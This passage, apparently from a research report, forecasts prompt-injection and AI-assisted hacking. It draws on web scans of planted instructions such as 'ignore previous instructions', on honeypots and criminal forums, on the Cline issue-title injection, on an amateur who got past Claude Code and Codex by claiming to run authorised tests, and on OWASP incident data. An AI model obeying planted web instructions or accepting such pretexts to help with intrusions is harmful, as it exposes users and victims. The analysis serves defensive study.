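*N*(*s*) = *C* × *s*^(−*a*)

*C* sets the overall size of the population, and the exponent *a* sets how quickly the number of qualified people falls as the required skill *s* rises. If a new tool halves the required skill, the number who qualify becomes *C* × (*s*/2)^(−*a*), which is 2^*a* times the old number. The table starts with an invented figure of 1,000 people who can carry out an attack that takes ten years of practice.

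| Exponent *a* | Qualify at 10 years | Qualify at 5 years | Qualify at 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,414 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 64,000 |

With an exponent of 2, halving the requirement adds 3,000 people, and halving it again adds another 12,000. The second case is roughly what would happen if a model let someone at AISI's second level, with one to three years' experience, do the work of someone at AISI's highest level.

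Nobody has measured the exponent for attackers, and the number of people with a given skill may not follow a power law. Under a power law, halving the skill requirement always multiplies the population by the same factor. If the number of people halved with every extra year of practice, lowering the requirement from ten years to five would multiply the population by 32, but lowering it from two years to one would only double it. A forecaster would then need to know the original requirement as well as how much it fell.

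The formula also fails for the easiest attacks. With an exponent of 2, it gives about 13 billion people with at least one day's practice, more than the world's population. So the model may apply to exploit chains that become easier, but it can't be used for a prompt that anyone can copy in an afternoon. Nearly everyone who can use a computer already has the skill to use such a prompt, so limits other than skill determine the number of attacks.

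### From qualifying to attacking

Most people who could carry out an attack never try. Suppose that 5% of the original 1,000 do, which gives 50 attackers, and that the requirement then halves, which with an exponent of 2 adds 3,000 capable people. If these newcomers are equally willing, the number of attackers rises to 200. If only 0.5% of them try, it rises to 65. If Schneier is right that newcomers have fewer scruples, and 10% of them try, it rises to 350.

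In this example, motive affects the number of attackers more than the exponent does. An exponent of 3 gives 85 attackers if 0.5% of newcomers try, while an exponent of 1 gives 150 if 10% try. Research on who takes up newly easy attacks, and why, would therefore improve a forecast more than a better estimate of how skill is distributed.

Payoff also limits how many people carry out attacks. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) argues that criminals want easy money and avoid extra work unless forced to do it. Many can still break in through years-old flaws, so they have little reason to ask a model for new ones. Any new method they do adopt may replace attacks they would have made anyway, so the number of people able to use it could rise steeply while the total number of incidents hardly changed.

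The release of GLM-5.3 was an early test. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, recalls warnings from April that it would be a disaster if criminals got hold of Mythos Preview. He thinks GLM-5.3 reached a similar level, yet more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, he saw little public evidence of a change. He points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. For instance, an attacker with the Firefox exploits still has to get people to visit his page.

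Lambert became more nervous after a wave of serious software flaws, including PHP2Shell, came to light in October, but he largely stood by his opinion. His observation is evidence that attacks did not immediately rise in proportion to the number of people who gained the ability to carry them out. It is much weaker evidence about the following year, because criminals need time to adopt a tool and victims may not discover or report a break-in for months.

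The population model also assumes that each attacker relies on their own skill. A shared prompt or program lets more people attack without becoming more skilled. The number of attackers then depends mainly on how many people hear about the prompt or program and want to use it, and that number can fall quickly when the attack stops working.

People who share an attack also tend to succeed or fail together. A commenter on Schneier's essay objected that a huge increase in script kiddies doesn't matter, because a defence that stops one of them stops them all. Suppose 100 people attack a company, each with a 1% chance of success. If their methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one person gets in is about 63%. If they all use the same program, and it either works on the company's systems or doesn't, that chance is 1%, but if the program works, all 100 get in.

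The expected number of successful attackers is one in both cases, so the commenter's objection is only half right. The extra script kiddies don't make a break-in more likely, but they make it worse when it happens. In a forecast, 100 people with the same tool are closer to one attacker with many accomplices than to 100 separate attackers. One new working method may change the forecast more than another thousand people using the old one.

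## Attacks seen in the world: scans, criminal use and individual cases

Anyone who runs a website can plant instructions for AI models on it, so the public web is a good place to check how many people try indirect prompt injection and why. Several teams have searched it since late 2025. Others have put decoy AI servers online, read criminals' forums or examined the accounts of people who misused a model.

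### Instructions planted on web pages

The most detailed count comes from Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". The search covered 1.2 billion web addresses and produced 27,860 matches. Many matches came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers checked the matches and confirmed 12,075 real instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

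The team then found more examples with Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. That brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 2,042 hosts (roughly, separate websites). The table shows what the instructions were for. Some had more than one aim, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

| Aim | Instructions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model or spoil its output | 8,894 | Return random numbers |
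| Protect text or personal data from reuse | 4,093 | Do not train on this content |
| Reveal that a visitor is a bot | 3,096 | Include a given word if you are an AI |
| Override the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | Ignore previous instructions and do something else |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | Write only a positive review |
| Steal information | 13 | Reveal the system prompt |

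Few of these look like crimes. In the Common Crawl data, the websites' own operators had written 81% of the instructions, and the usual targets were programs that copy text from the web. Much of the disruption was probably meant to annoy AI companies. Only 13 of the 15,387 instructions were meant to steal information, and 157 contained destructive commands, such as deleting a database. Another 48 promoted a job candidate, like the doctored CV mentioned earlier.

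Most of the people who placed these instructions also seem to have copied their text or written something very similar to other people's. 54 templates account for 95% of the instructions. One template appears on 1,018 hosts, half of the total, and almost the same number of hosts carry an instruction in X-LLM, a header field that a server sends before the page. If these are the same hosts, as they probably are given the similar counts, one widely copied configuration could account for half the websites in the study. The number of hosts is therefore a poor estimate of the number of people involved.

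The search method finds simple attacks most easily. It looked for known English phrases, so it would miss instructions in other languages or unusual wording. It could also miss instructions that a website shows only to AI agents. Someone who wants to steal from a particular company through its AI assistant would probably send an email instead of publishing a page. The scan is good evidence that crude instructions are already common and mostly not criminal, but it can't show how many skilled attackers there are.

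Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether 100 of the instructions worked by asking 13 models to summarise the pages in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). Small models did so 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text, which removes the signs that a passage was hidden from human readers. The rate for closed models was 0.6% across all formats. Some runs failed only because the page was too long for the model. None of the models had tools, so the results don't show what would happen to an agent that can send mail or spend money.

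Many of the instructions had been online for a long time. Of the pages the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier, 66% already contained one. An author who leaves the same text up for a year probably isn't adapting it to new models the way contestants in the prompt injection competitions did.

Google published a similar scan in April 2026 that used pattern matching, then its Gemini model, then human reviewers. The reviewers found pranks, attempts to improve a business's standing in AI search results, and instructions meant to keep AI agents away. One trap sent agents to a page that never finishes loading. A few instructions aimed to steal data or delete files, but most of these seemed to come from website owners who were experimenting. Google saw little use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

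Google found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025. This figure is hard to use in a forecast because Google gave no totals, so the number could have risen from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Editions of Common Crawl also vary in size from two to three billion pages, and Google didn't say whether it had adjusted for that.

The most elaborate example came from the security company Palo Alto Networks, which published a study of pages its systems had detected in March 2026. One page advertised military-style glasses with a fake discount and contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI ad checker approve the advertisement. The hiding methods included invisible text, encoded text and instructions that a script assembled only after the page had loaded. This took some knowledge of web programming, but the page's author had numbered and labelled the tricks in the code,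 which suggests they were working through a list of known methods rather than inventing new ones. The company knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a working ad checker.

Other pages in the study had instructions for an agent to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, buy running shoes or make a donation. About 85% of the instructions relied on a persuasive pretext, such as a claim to come from an administrator, and 38% were plainly visible on the page. Attempts to destroy data made up 14% of the total, whereas destructive commands made up only about 1% of what Khodayari and colleagues found. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against malicious websites, so its systems may come across more of them than a general archive does. It also published percentages without saying how many pages they were based on.

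*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Forcepoint, another security vendor, describes ten examples from live websites, including attempts at financial fraud and theft of the keys that give programs access to online services. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint's researchers thought that templates shared across several websites suggested "organized tooling". The larger study by Khodayari and colleagues weakens this inference, because it shows that website owners with no criminal purpose also share templates.

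Better evidence of organised activity may emerge. In *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Underhill (2026) reported in August that criminals are developing indirect prompt injection tools to target AI agents. A finished tool would let buyers attack without writing their own injections, much as exploit kits did for software flaws. The development of these tools is an early warning, but it doesn't show that anyone has been robbed with them.

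### Decoy AI servers

A honeypot is a decoy system with no legitimate users, so any visit to it is suspicious. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes four honeypots set up to imitate Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models. Owners sometimes leave real Ollama servers open to the internet without a password. Over 84 days in the summer of 2026, the decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses.

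In about 79% of requests, visitors checked which models or which version of the software the server had. In another 56,063, they tried to use a model, usually with a trivial test such as a multiplication. Some asked the model to print the text before the request, which could expose a system prompt or somebody else's conversation. Only 19 requests were for something plainly harmful, such as a recipe for methamphetamine.

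Visitors made 501 requests to download models already altered so that they no longer refuse, compared with the 19 harmful prompts. This fits the argument that open-weight models let people avoid jailbreaking. But download requests of all kinds came from only 45 addresses, so a few people or programs may have made these 501.

Other visitors tried to read the server's password files or make it mine cryptocurrency, instead of attacking the model. One visitor gave models names containing the reference numbers of known software flaws, but some of the numbers were unrelated to Ollama or didn't exist. The visitor was probably using a tool or an AI model without checking the output, which is roughly what a "script kiddie" does.

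Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026), in *InferD*, ran a decoy that imitated a wider range of AI services for eight weeks. It received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses, and 71% of the addresses sent only one. But three addresses sent a set of 601 requests, each carrying a program for stealing passwords and access keys. The program could search for about 80 kinds of credentials by name and return them inside an ordinary-looking reply, so a company watching for suspicious outgoing connections would not detect the theft. A second version that supported more cloud services appeared three days later.

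Whoever wrote that program knew a great deal about cloud computing, though the people sending it may have known much less. LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to models, has a feature that runs a command to test a connection, and the attack exploited it. The most skilled attack on these decoys was therefore conventional code aimed at the software around a model, and it didn't need to persuade a model of anything.

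Neither honeypot ran a real model, so an attacker who tried a long conversation would soon notice that the answers were canned. Hammouchi and Lenzini recorded no visits in which an attacker worked through several steps with an agent's tools, and they describe their results as a test of the honeypot, not a measurement of the threat. The honeypots show that people who find an unprotected model mostly check whether they can use it for free. They also had no private mailbox to steal from, so they give little information about attacks on email assistants.

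### What criminals discuss

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, looked for signs that AI was helping beginners into cybercrime. They collected 97,895 AI-related forum threads dating from November 2022 to December 2025 and read about 3,200 of them. They found little evidence that AI was helping people overcome a lack of skill. Beginners mostly did better with ready-made scripts, which were already easy to get. People who could already program saved some time, often on legitimate work, by asking a chatbot instead of searching the web.

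The forums also carried advertisements for "Dark AI", chatbots that supposedly had special training for crime and no safeguards. Many members asked for free access, but few reported doing anything useful with the chatbots. The apparent developers of one well-known product eventually admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

Jailbreaks for mainstream chatbots became harder to find after late 2024, and usually worked for a week or less. Members turned to open-weight models, where old jailbreaks keep working, but found them slower and less capable. Hughes and colleagues are generally critical of claims about AI and crime, but concluded that safeguards were making it harder for beginners to use AI for crime on a large scale. This supports the view that copying a jailbreak takes little skill, but relying on copied jailbreaks takes constant effort.

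Forum posts are an imperfect record because people with a profitable method have good reason to keep it secret. The researchers answer that sellers on these forums would gain customers and status by demonstrating a method that worked, and that members openly discussed the areas where AI was useful. University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* lists these as hiding patterns that defenders look for and running social media bots for harassment and fraud. A more serious problem for forecasters is that the threads behind these findings predate the open-weight models that came close to the best closed ones at hacking in 2026, so complaints about weak local models may already be out of date.

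An earlier study found a similarly small market. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) gathered 16,106 listings from three forums and found 32 that promoted or discussed models without safeguards. About 20 of the 32 advertised applications. In the rest, people who understood language models explained how to build one.

Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) reported in June that criminals were increasingly using AI for routine work, such as writing phishing messages, but had not taken up fully autonomous hacking as expected. Rapid7 sells security services and would gain more from a frightening report, so this moderate conclusion is somewhat more credible.

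### Anthropic's banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to identify the attack techniques. These are cases of misuse, not attacks on Claude.

About two thirds of the users had asked for help with malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement from one machine to others on the same network. Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of ratings for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible impact. The 54 averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

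Technical skill was a poor guide to the score. After removing skill from the score, Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between skill and what remained, so differences in skill accounted for roughly 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques a person used was an equally weak guide. The researchers concluded that what separated low from high risk was "no longer technical skill but orchestration", meaning the ability to set up a model to carry out many stages of an attack by itself.

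The main example is a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The attackers connected Claude Code, a coding agent, to freely available hacking tools and had it break into government and infrastructure networks with little human help. The group got the maximum risk score of 100, but it used 30 techniques, which was above the median of 16 and fewer than some low-risk users.

The low correlation is a useful finding, but the conclusion about orchestration has weaker support. The study didn't measure orchestration across the 832 accounts, and the argument for it relies heavily on that one campaign. The score measures how concerning a person's use of AI was, not how much damage they did. A novice may score higher because the model did more of the work, which would reduce the correlation with skill. Connecting an agent to hacking tools so that it can run an intrusion also takes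 technical skill, though a different kind from writing exploits.

The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers also saw more people of low and medium skill using Claude during live intrusions, whereas such people had previously used it mainly to prepare. This is stronger evidence that amateurs are gaining ability than anything in the forum study. The two findings are compatible because the forum threads cover ordinary members over three years, while Anthropic selected people whose malicious use was extensive enough to document.

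### Four cases

Individual cases can show which step of an attack needed skill. Of the four cases below, all reported as AI attacks, only the first was an attack on a model through the text it read.

The developers of Cline, a coding assistant, used an AI agent to sort the problem reports, or "issues", that anyone could post on its page on the code-sharing website GitHub. The agent read each issue's title as part of its prompt. In early February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan published a way to exploit this. Instructions in a title could make the agent run an attacker's code, and the attacker could then get from the sorting system to the system that releases new versions of Cline.

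Posting the title took no skill, but getting from one system to the other took expert knowledge of how GitHub builds software. Later that month, an unknown person used the weakness to publish an altered version of Cline. Khan had already done the expert work, so the attacker could copy much of the exploit chain that followed the initial prompt injection. The altered version installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers without their consent. OpenClaw is not malware, so the harm was small compared with what the same access would have allowed.

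Ahmed (2026), in *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts*, reports that an attacker with almost no hacking ability broke into at least 14 companies using Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can both run commands on their own. His prompts were vague and full of typos, and the agents supplied the technical knowledge.

In more than 1,000 sessions, Claude flagged a policy violation nine times and Codex once. The attacker got around these objections by claiming to be carrying out an authorised security test. This very simple jailbreak works because real security testers make the same requests, and a model can't check the claim from the conversation alone. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic has since begun to send riskier requests of this kind through a programme that verifies security professionals.

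Although AI had helped him break in, the attacker's lack of skill showed in how he protected himself. He kept his tools on a server he had broken into, and its owner knew members of OALABS, a malware research group. The owner found the intrusion and gave the group the attacker's whole working folder, including his conversations with the agents.

**The Mexican government.** According to the security firm Gambit, an unidentified attacker used Claude in a series of intrusions into Mexican government agencies around the turn of 2026 and stole data from them. This was also misuse. Ahmed notes that the attacker used a similar pretext, claiming to be hunting for flaws under a "bug bounty", a scheme in which organisations pay people who report weaknesses. The attacker had to persist to overcome Claude's objections. How much the attacker already knew about hacking is less clear than in the case of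 the 14 companies, where researchers had the full record, so this case is weaker evidence about what a beginner can do.

**McKinsey's Lilli.** Lilli is an AI assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its staff. In March 2026 the security firm CodeWall announced that its AI agent had broken into Lilli. The agent used an ordinary flaw in the web application, although headlines suggested a new kind of attack on AI. Parts of the application required no login, and one of them was open to SQL injection, so the agent didn't need to trick Lilli's model.

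CodeWall's agent did the technical work, but specialists had built the agent. They also reported the flaw to McKinsey, so this was a demonstration on a live system and not a crime. The case still matters for AI security because the database held the assistant's system prompts as well as users' conversations. A criminal with the same access could have edited those prompts to change what Lilli told McKinsey's staff, without using prompt injection. Counting this as a prompt-based attack would mislead a forecaster about the skill such attacks require, since preventing it called for conventional web security.

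### Demonstrations and incidents

Researchers have demonstrated much more serious prompt injections than the scans have found. EchoLeak and ForcedLeak, described earlier, could both extract private data from widely used business software. They show that such attacks are possible, but not how often criminals carry them out. The researchers chose the target, had time to study it and stopped once they had shown that the attack worked. Criminals also need a way to profit from the attack, and the attack has to be easier than the methods they already use.

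Hughes and colleagues make the same objection to laboratory studies of jailbreaking. They compare these studies with work on Rowhammer, a technique for corrupting a computer's memory that researchers have studied extensively but ordinary criminals hardly use. The comparison isn't perfect, because a working prompt is far easier to copy than an attack on memory chips. The Cline case shows how quickly a demonstration can turn into an incident when the researcher's method is public and the weakness hasn't been fixed. A demonstration is therefore better evidence about the near future if other people can easily reuse it.

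The attacks that become public are also a biased sample. Careless attackers are easier to catch and more likely to be beginners. Suppose 100 careless and 100 careful people break into companies, and defenders identify 40% of the careless ones but only 5% of the careful ones. Careless attackers would then make up 40 of the 45 known cases, or 89%, but only half of the real ones. The story of the 14 companies proves that an amateur can do this, but a collection of such stories would exaggerate amateurs' share of attacks.

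The two kinds of attack can be hard to detect for different reasons. An AI company can search its own records for misuse, as Anthropic did, but not when someone runs an open-weight model privately. A successful indirect injection may leave even less evidence, because the victim sees only that an assistant did something odd and may not know to look for a planted instruction. The scans find planted instructions but don't show whether any agent obeyed them.

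Companies also choose what to publish. Security vendors gain customers when a threat looks serious, and AI developers like to report the attacks they stopped, but few victims have a reason to describe their own mistakes. The number of published cases can rise because attacks increase, detection improves or more companies decide to write about them. Anthropic acknowledges that better detection may explain part of the increase in risky accounts, but it has not published enough to show how much.

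## Incident records and surveys, and the forecasts drawn from them

Security teams can estimate how common prompt injection is by counting recorded incidents or surveying practitioners. In August 2026 the security organisation OWASP compared the two methods for the new edition of its Top 10, a list of the main risks in applications built on language models. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it came twelfth by number of recorded incidents, too low to make the list.

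### Votes and records in the OWASP Top 10

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement alone. For 2026, OWASP also collected 7,714 records from public databases. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project built classifiers (programs that sort texts into categories) for these records, and 6,639 had enough detail to sort. The other 1,075 (14%) were left out, so any kind of attack that people tend to describe vaguely would be underrepresented.

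The survey was much smaller. *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026), a RockCyber blog post by Rock Lambros, puts it at roughly 29 practitioners. Cyber Security News names Lambros as one of the project's two leads. Other accounts suggest a far larger vote. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) refers to the judgement of "hundreds of practitioners", and the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) says that hundreds of experts contributed to the new edition. Both figures can be right if most of the experts worked on the text and only about 29 answered the survey. With about 29 respondents, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way, even if they were a random sample of the profession.

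OWASP gave the vote about three quarters of the weight and the incident data one quarter. According to ReversingLabs, it reasoned that the list is a consensus product and one noisy year of data shouldn't override it. These weights don't fully explain the result. A weighted average of ranks gives prompt injection 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75. Invicti describes sensitive information disclosure, which placed second, as the entry on which the vote and the data fully agreed. Its average would then be 2, putting it first. OWASP presumably combined scores or tiers instead of ranks, or used its own judgement to keep prompt injection on top. Either way, first place on the list doesn't measure how often prompt injection happens.

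OWASP also uses the word "incident" broadly. Three of its four sources (CVE, GitHub Security Advisories and OSV) are catalogues of software vulnerabilities, and the fourth, AIAAIC, collects public reports of harm and controversy involving AI. The catalogues list a vulnerability once someone reports it, whether or not an attacker ever uses it, so many of the 6,639 records may involve no harm. The same flaw can appear in all three catalogues, so the counts depend on how well OWASP removed duplicates. Prompt injection ranked twelfth, but its rank could have been different with another mix of databases.

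### What a kappa of 0.20 means

RockCyber measures the agreement between the two rankings with Cohen's kappa, which shows how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

*A* is the share of items that get the same label from both sides, and *C* is the share that would match by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. OWASP's kappa was 0.20, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.57.

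In an invented example, the vote and the record each sort 20 risks into ten "high" and ten "low". They would agree on about ten by chance (*C* = 0.5). If they agree on 12 (*A* = 0.6), only two more than chance would give, kappa is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.20.

The example also helps explain the wide interval. A standard approximation for the uncertainty in kappa is √(*A*(1 − *A*) / (*n*(1 − *C*)²)), where *n* is the number of items. With 20 risks, this gives 0.22 and a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.56, almost the same as OWASP's. OWASP may have calculated its interval differently, but the close match suggests that the interval is wide because the list contains few risks. Collecting thousands more incidents would make the ranking by incidents more precise but would not narrow this interval much.

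The interval includes zero, so the two rankings may agree only by chance. It also includes a kappa of 0.57, which most statisticians would call moderate agreement, so the result doesn't show that the practitioners were guessing. Kappa measures agreement across the whole list, so it can't be used to decide whether prompt injection should rank first or twelfth.

People can apply the OWASP categories fairly consistently when they read the same texts. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026), two annotators with detailed instructions independently labeled 100 vulnerability reports using the 2025 categories and reached a kappa of 0.76. The low agreement in OWASP's comparison is therefore more likely to come from differences between what practitioners focus on and what databases record than from confusion about what the categories mean.

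### Why prompt injection ranks so low in the record

OWASP's report credits defenders for the low count: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). Invicti goes further and says low counts mean the defences are working.

The best models now resist most attacks, as the Gray Swan results showed, so better defences may be part of the explanation. But ten incidents could come from 1,000 attempts with a 1% success rate or from 20 attempts with a 50% success rate, and the databases don't record attempts. Better defences also don't explain the vulnerability catalogues well. Security researchers get credit for reporting flaws, so the catalogues should contain more reports as more researchers work on prompt injection. Steve Wilson, who founded the project,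 told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, better defences alone are unlikely to explain why the most feared attack fell to twelfth.

Lambros, writing for RockCyber, puts more weight on how the databases work. A CVE entry describes a flaw in a particular version of a product. In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions as it was built to do, but they come from an untrusted source. There may therefore be no version to name, no patch to issue and no vendor who agrees that anything is broken.

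The study by Shifat and colleagues allows a partial check of this. They collected 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language models or related software, removed those about unrelated packages, and labelled a random sample of 100, allowing several labels per advisory.

| Risk | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain (compromised or vulnerable components) | 44 |
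| Excessive agency (a model with too much freedom or access) | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption (running up costs or exhausting resources) | 17 |
| Improper output handling (trusting a model's output without checks) | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in how applications store and retrieve text) | 1 |

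Prompt injection came third here, with 18 cases in a sample of 100. Its exact rank means little, because a sample that small can't reliably separate 17, 18 and 20, but 18 cases are enough to show that the databases do record prompt injections, though often under another name. In one advisory, an attacker's prompt could change what a model passed to a tool, and the software then ran the result as a command. The standard label for such a flaw is command injection, and no field in the advisory shows that a language model was involved, so someone searching by label for prompt injections would miss it.

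Overlapping categories may matter even more. Of the 18 prompt injection advisories, 13 also involved excessive agency, improper output handling or both. If each advisory could have only one label and those 13 went to the other categories, prompt injection would drop to five. If OWASP's classifiers chose a single category for each record, that alone could explain much of the gap between first and twelfth.

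Finding most of these flaws required understanding how an application passes a model's output to other code. The databases therefore contain many attacks that begin with ordinary text but took a specialist to discover. This makes them a poor place to look for attacks by people who just tried a sentence and got lucky.

Another possibility is that victims don't notice the attacks. Lambros points out that monitoring software usually looks for errors, repeated attempts and malformed output, while a model following a planted instruction gives a fluent, confident answer. Ransomware, by contrast, leaves a note demanding money. There is some support for this idea in the results for misinformation, which practitioners ranked near the bottom but which came near the top by number of incidents. A reader can check a false answer and complain about it, but someone who doesn't know that their assistant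 forwarded a file can't complain. This could explain why few prompt injections appear in a database of harms such as AIAAIC, but not a low count in the vulnerability catalogues, because a researcher can report a flaw that has never had a victim.

Practitioners may also overrate the threat. Those who work on prompt injection often see impressive demonstrations, and many of them sell protection against it. Scans of the public web are the best evidence for this view because they look for attempts directly and so don't depend on victims noticing. Almost none of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were meant to steal information, although web scans don't cover instructions sent by email.

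The way the databases label flaws probably explains much of prompt injection's low rank in the vulnerability catalogues, and a shortage of serious attempts probably explains part of its low rank in the record of harms. Successful defence is a less well supported explanation, because testing it would require figures for blocked attempts, which nobody has published. The practitioners may still have been right to put prompt injection first, since a ranking of what to prepare for can reasonably include severe attacks that have hardly happened yet.

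Lambros advises companies to spend first on risks where the vote and the record agree, such as excessive agency, and to weigh both against their own data. That is sensible for budgeting, but the agreement is less useful for forecasting, because a risk's place in two rankings doesn't show how many times a year it will occur.

### How the AI Incident Database collects cases

The AI Incident Database, maintained by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, is closer to a record of actual harm. People submit published reports, mostly news stories, and editors group all reports about the same event into a single incident. The database also covers near misses, and it includes incidents as varied as deepfakes and self-driving car accidents, so most of them have nothing to do with prompt-based attacks. It recorded 233 incidents for 2024.

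A case enters the database only if the victim notices it, somebody makes it public, and somebody submits a report. Suppose victims notice 20% of successful prompt injections, 20% of those become public, and half of the public cases reach the database. The database would then contain 2% of the real total, so five recorded cases would represent 250 real ones. If better monitoring raised the share that victims notice to 40%, the number of recorded cases would double even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

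The percentage of AI incidents that get recorded is unknown, and it can change for trivial reasons. One person has compiled about half of the reports in the database. If that person took a year off, the number of recorded incidents would fall even if just as many occurred.

### A forecast of recorded incidents to 2030

In January 2026, a team that began its work at a forecasting hackathon used the database to predict that the number of AI incidents recorded per year would be 6 to 11 times as high by 2030. Over five years, that means growing by about 43% to 62% a year, or doubling every 17 to 23 months.

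The team used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts of events. It assumes that events occur independently around an average rate, and that this rate grows or shrinks by a constant factor each year. Recorded incidents began to rise much faster around 2021, so the team allowed the growth rate to change at that point. In outline, if λ is the expected number of incidents in year *t*, the model is:

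log λ = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × max(0, *t* − 2021)

The expected number is multiplied by *e*^*b* each year before 2021, when the last term is zero, and by *e*^(*b* + *c*) each year after 2021. The team gave recent years more weight and used the usual pattern of reports over a year to scale up the incomplete count for 2025. A second model, a logistic regression, estimated how the total would divide among seven areas of risk.

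The team ran many simulations with slightly different assumptions and used them to calculate 90% prediction intervals. These are ranges that should contain the true number about nine times out of ten, provided that the future resembles the years used to build the model. Most of an interval's width must come from uncertainty about growth, because chance (Poisson) variation around a prediction of exactly 1,000 incidents would give a 90% range of only about 950 to 1,050.

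The team also tested the method on 2022 to 2024 by fitting the model to earlier years, predicting up to three years ahead and comparing its accuracy with that of a simple baseline that extended the recent average. The model didn't beat the baseline every year, but it did much better in 2024, when incidents surged. This is only modest support for the method, because any model that assumes growth will do well in a year of rapid growth, and the team used the same tests to set the width of its intervals. Three years of results are also weak evidence for the accuracy of a five-year forecast.

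The bigger difficulty is that reporting and AI use both grow. The number of recorded incidents equals the amount of AI use times the rate of incidents per use times the share of incidents recorded. The table shows four ways to get an eightfold increase, which is within the team's range.

| AI use | Incidents per use | Share recorded | Recorded incidents | Real incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | Unchanged | Unchanged | 8 times | 8 times |
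| 4 times | Unchanged | 2 times | 8 times | 4 times |
| 4 times | Half | 4 times | 8 times | 2 times |
| 2 times | 4 times | Unchanged | 8 times | 8 times |

AI has become twice as safe per use in the third row and four times as dangerous in the fourth, yet the database would look the same. The team acknowledges that it forecast recorded incidents, not harm, and suggests using the amount of media coverage of AI incidents to estimate how much detection has changed. Until someone does that, the forecast is more useful for estimating how many cases a regulator will have to read than how many attacks will succeed.

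The share of incidents recorded can also jump when the law changes. In September 2026, the EU began requiring makers of digital products to report actively exploited vulnerabilities. Constantin (2026), in an article for The Next Web on the new OWASP list, describes this duty as "aimed elsewhere", so it may have little effect on records of prompt injection. A similar duty for AI incidents would probably cause a sudden rise in known cases, which would wrongly appear as a rise in attacks in a model fitted to past counts.

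The forecast is also a limited guide to prompt-based attacks. The team expects the fastest growth in malicious misuse, misinformation and system safety failures, but its classification, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, puts attacks on AI systems under privacy and security. Security staff who applied the headline growth rate to prompt injection would be relying mostly on incidents involving deepfakes, fraud and wrong answers.

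### What researchers expected in 2025

Surveys can collect forecasts directly, without waiting for incident records to accumulate. In the spring of 2025, the security researcher Matthew Jagielski asked people at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, what worst outcome of prompt injection they expected that year. *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll* (Jagielski, 2025) lists 22 people who answered this question, many of them well-known specialists at AI companies and universities. Some gave more than one answer.

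| Expected outcome | People | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent writes or installs malicious code | 12 | The attack on Cline's users, in February 2026 |
| Theft of private data | 11 | EchoLeak and ForcedLeak, both demonstrations by researchers |
| Influence on people's opinions and purchases | 5 | Many web pages with planted promotion by October 2025, but no measure of their effect |
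| Loss of money through an agent or trading program | 3 | Planted payment instructions, in a study from March 2026 |

One other person mentioned self-driving cars, but wanted to extend the prediction to 2026.

The most popular answer had the right kind of attack but was off by a few weeks on the date. Some participants had doubted it because coding agents mostly work on code that their users already trust. The Cline case shows the weakness in that argument, because the agent also read problem reports from strangers, but the harm was small.

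The five people who expected widespread influence made the best prediction about frequency. In the web scan by Khodayari and colleagues, instructions to promote something outnumbered instructions to steal information by more than 100 to one. Whether this was the "worst" outcome depends on how one compares thousands of slightly biased recommendations with one stolen mailbox. Jagielski warned that this question might have no clear answer even in hindsight.

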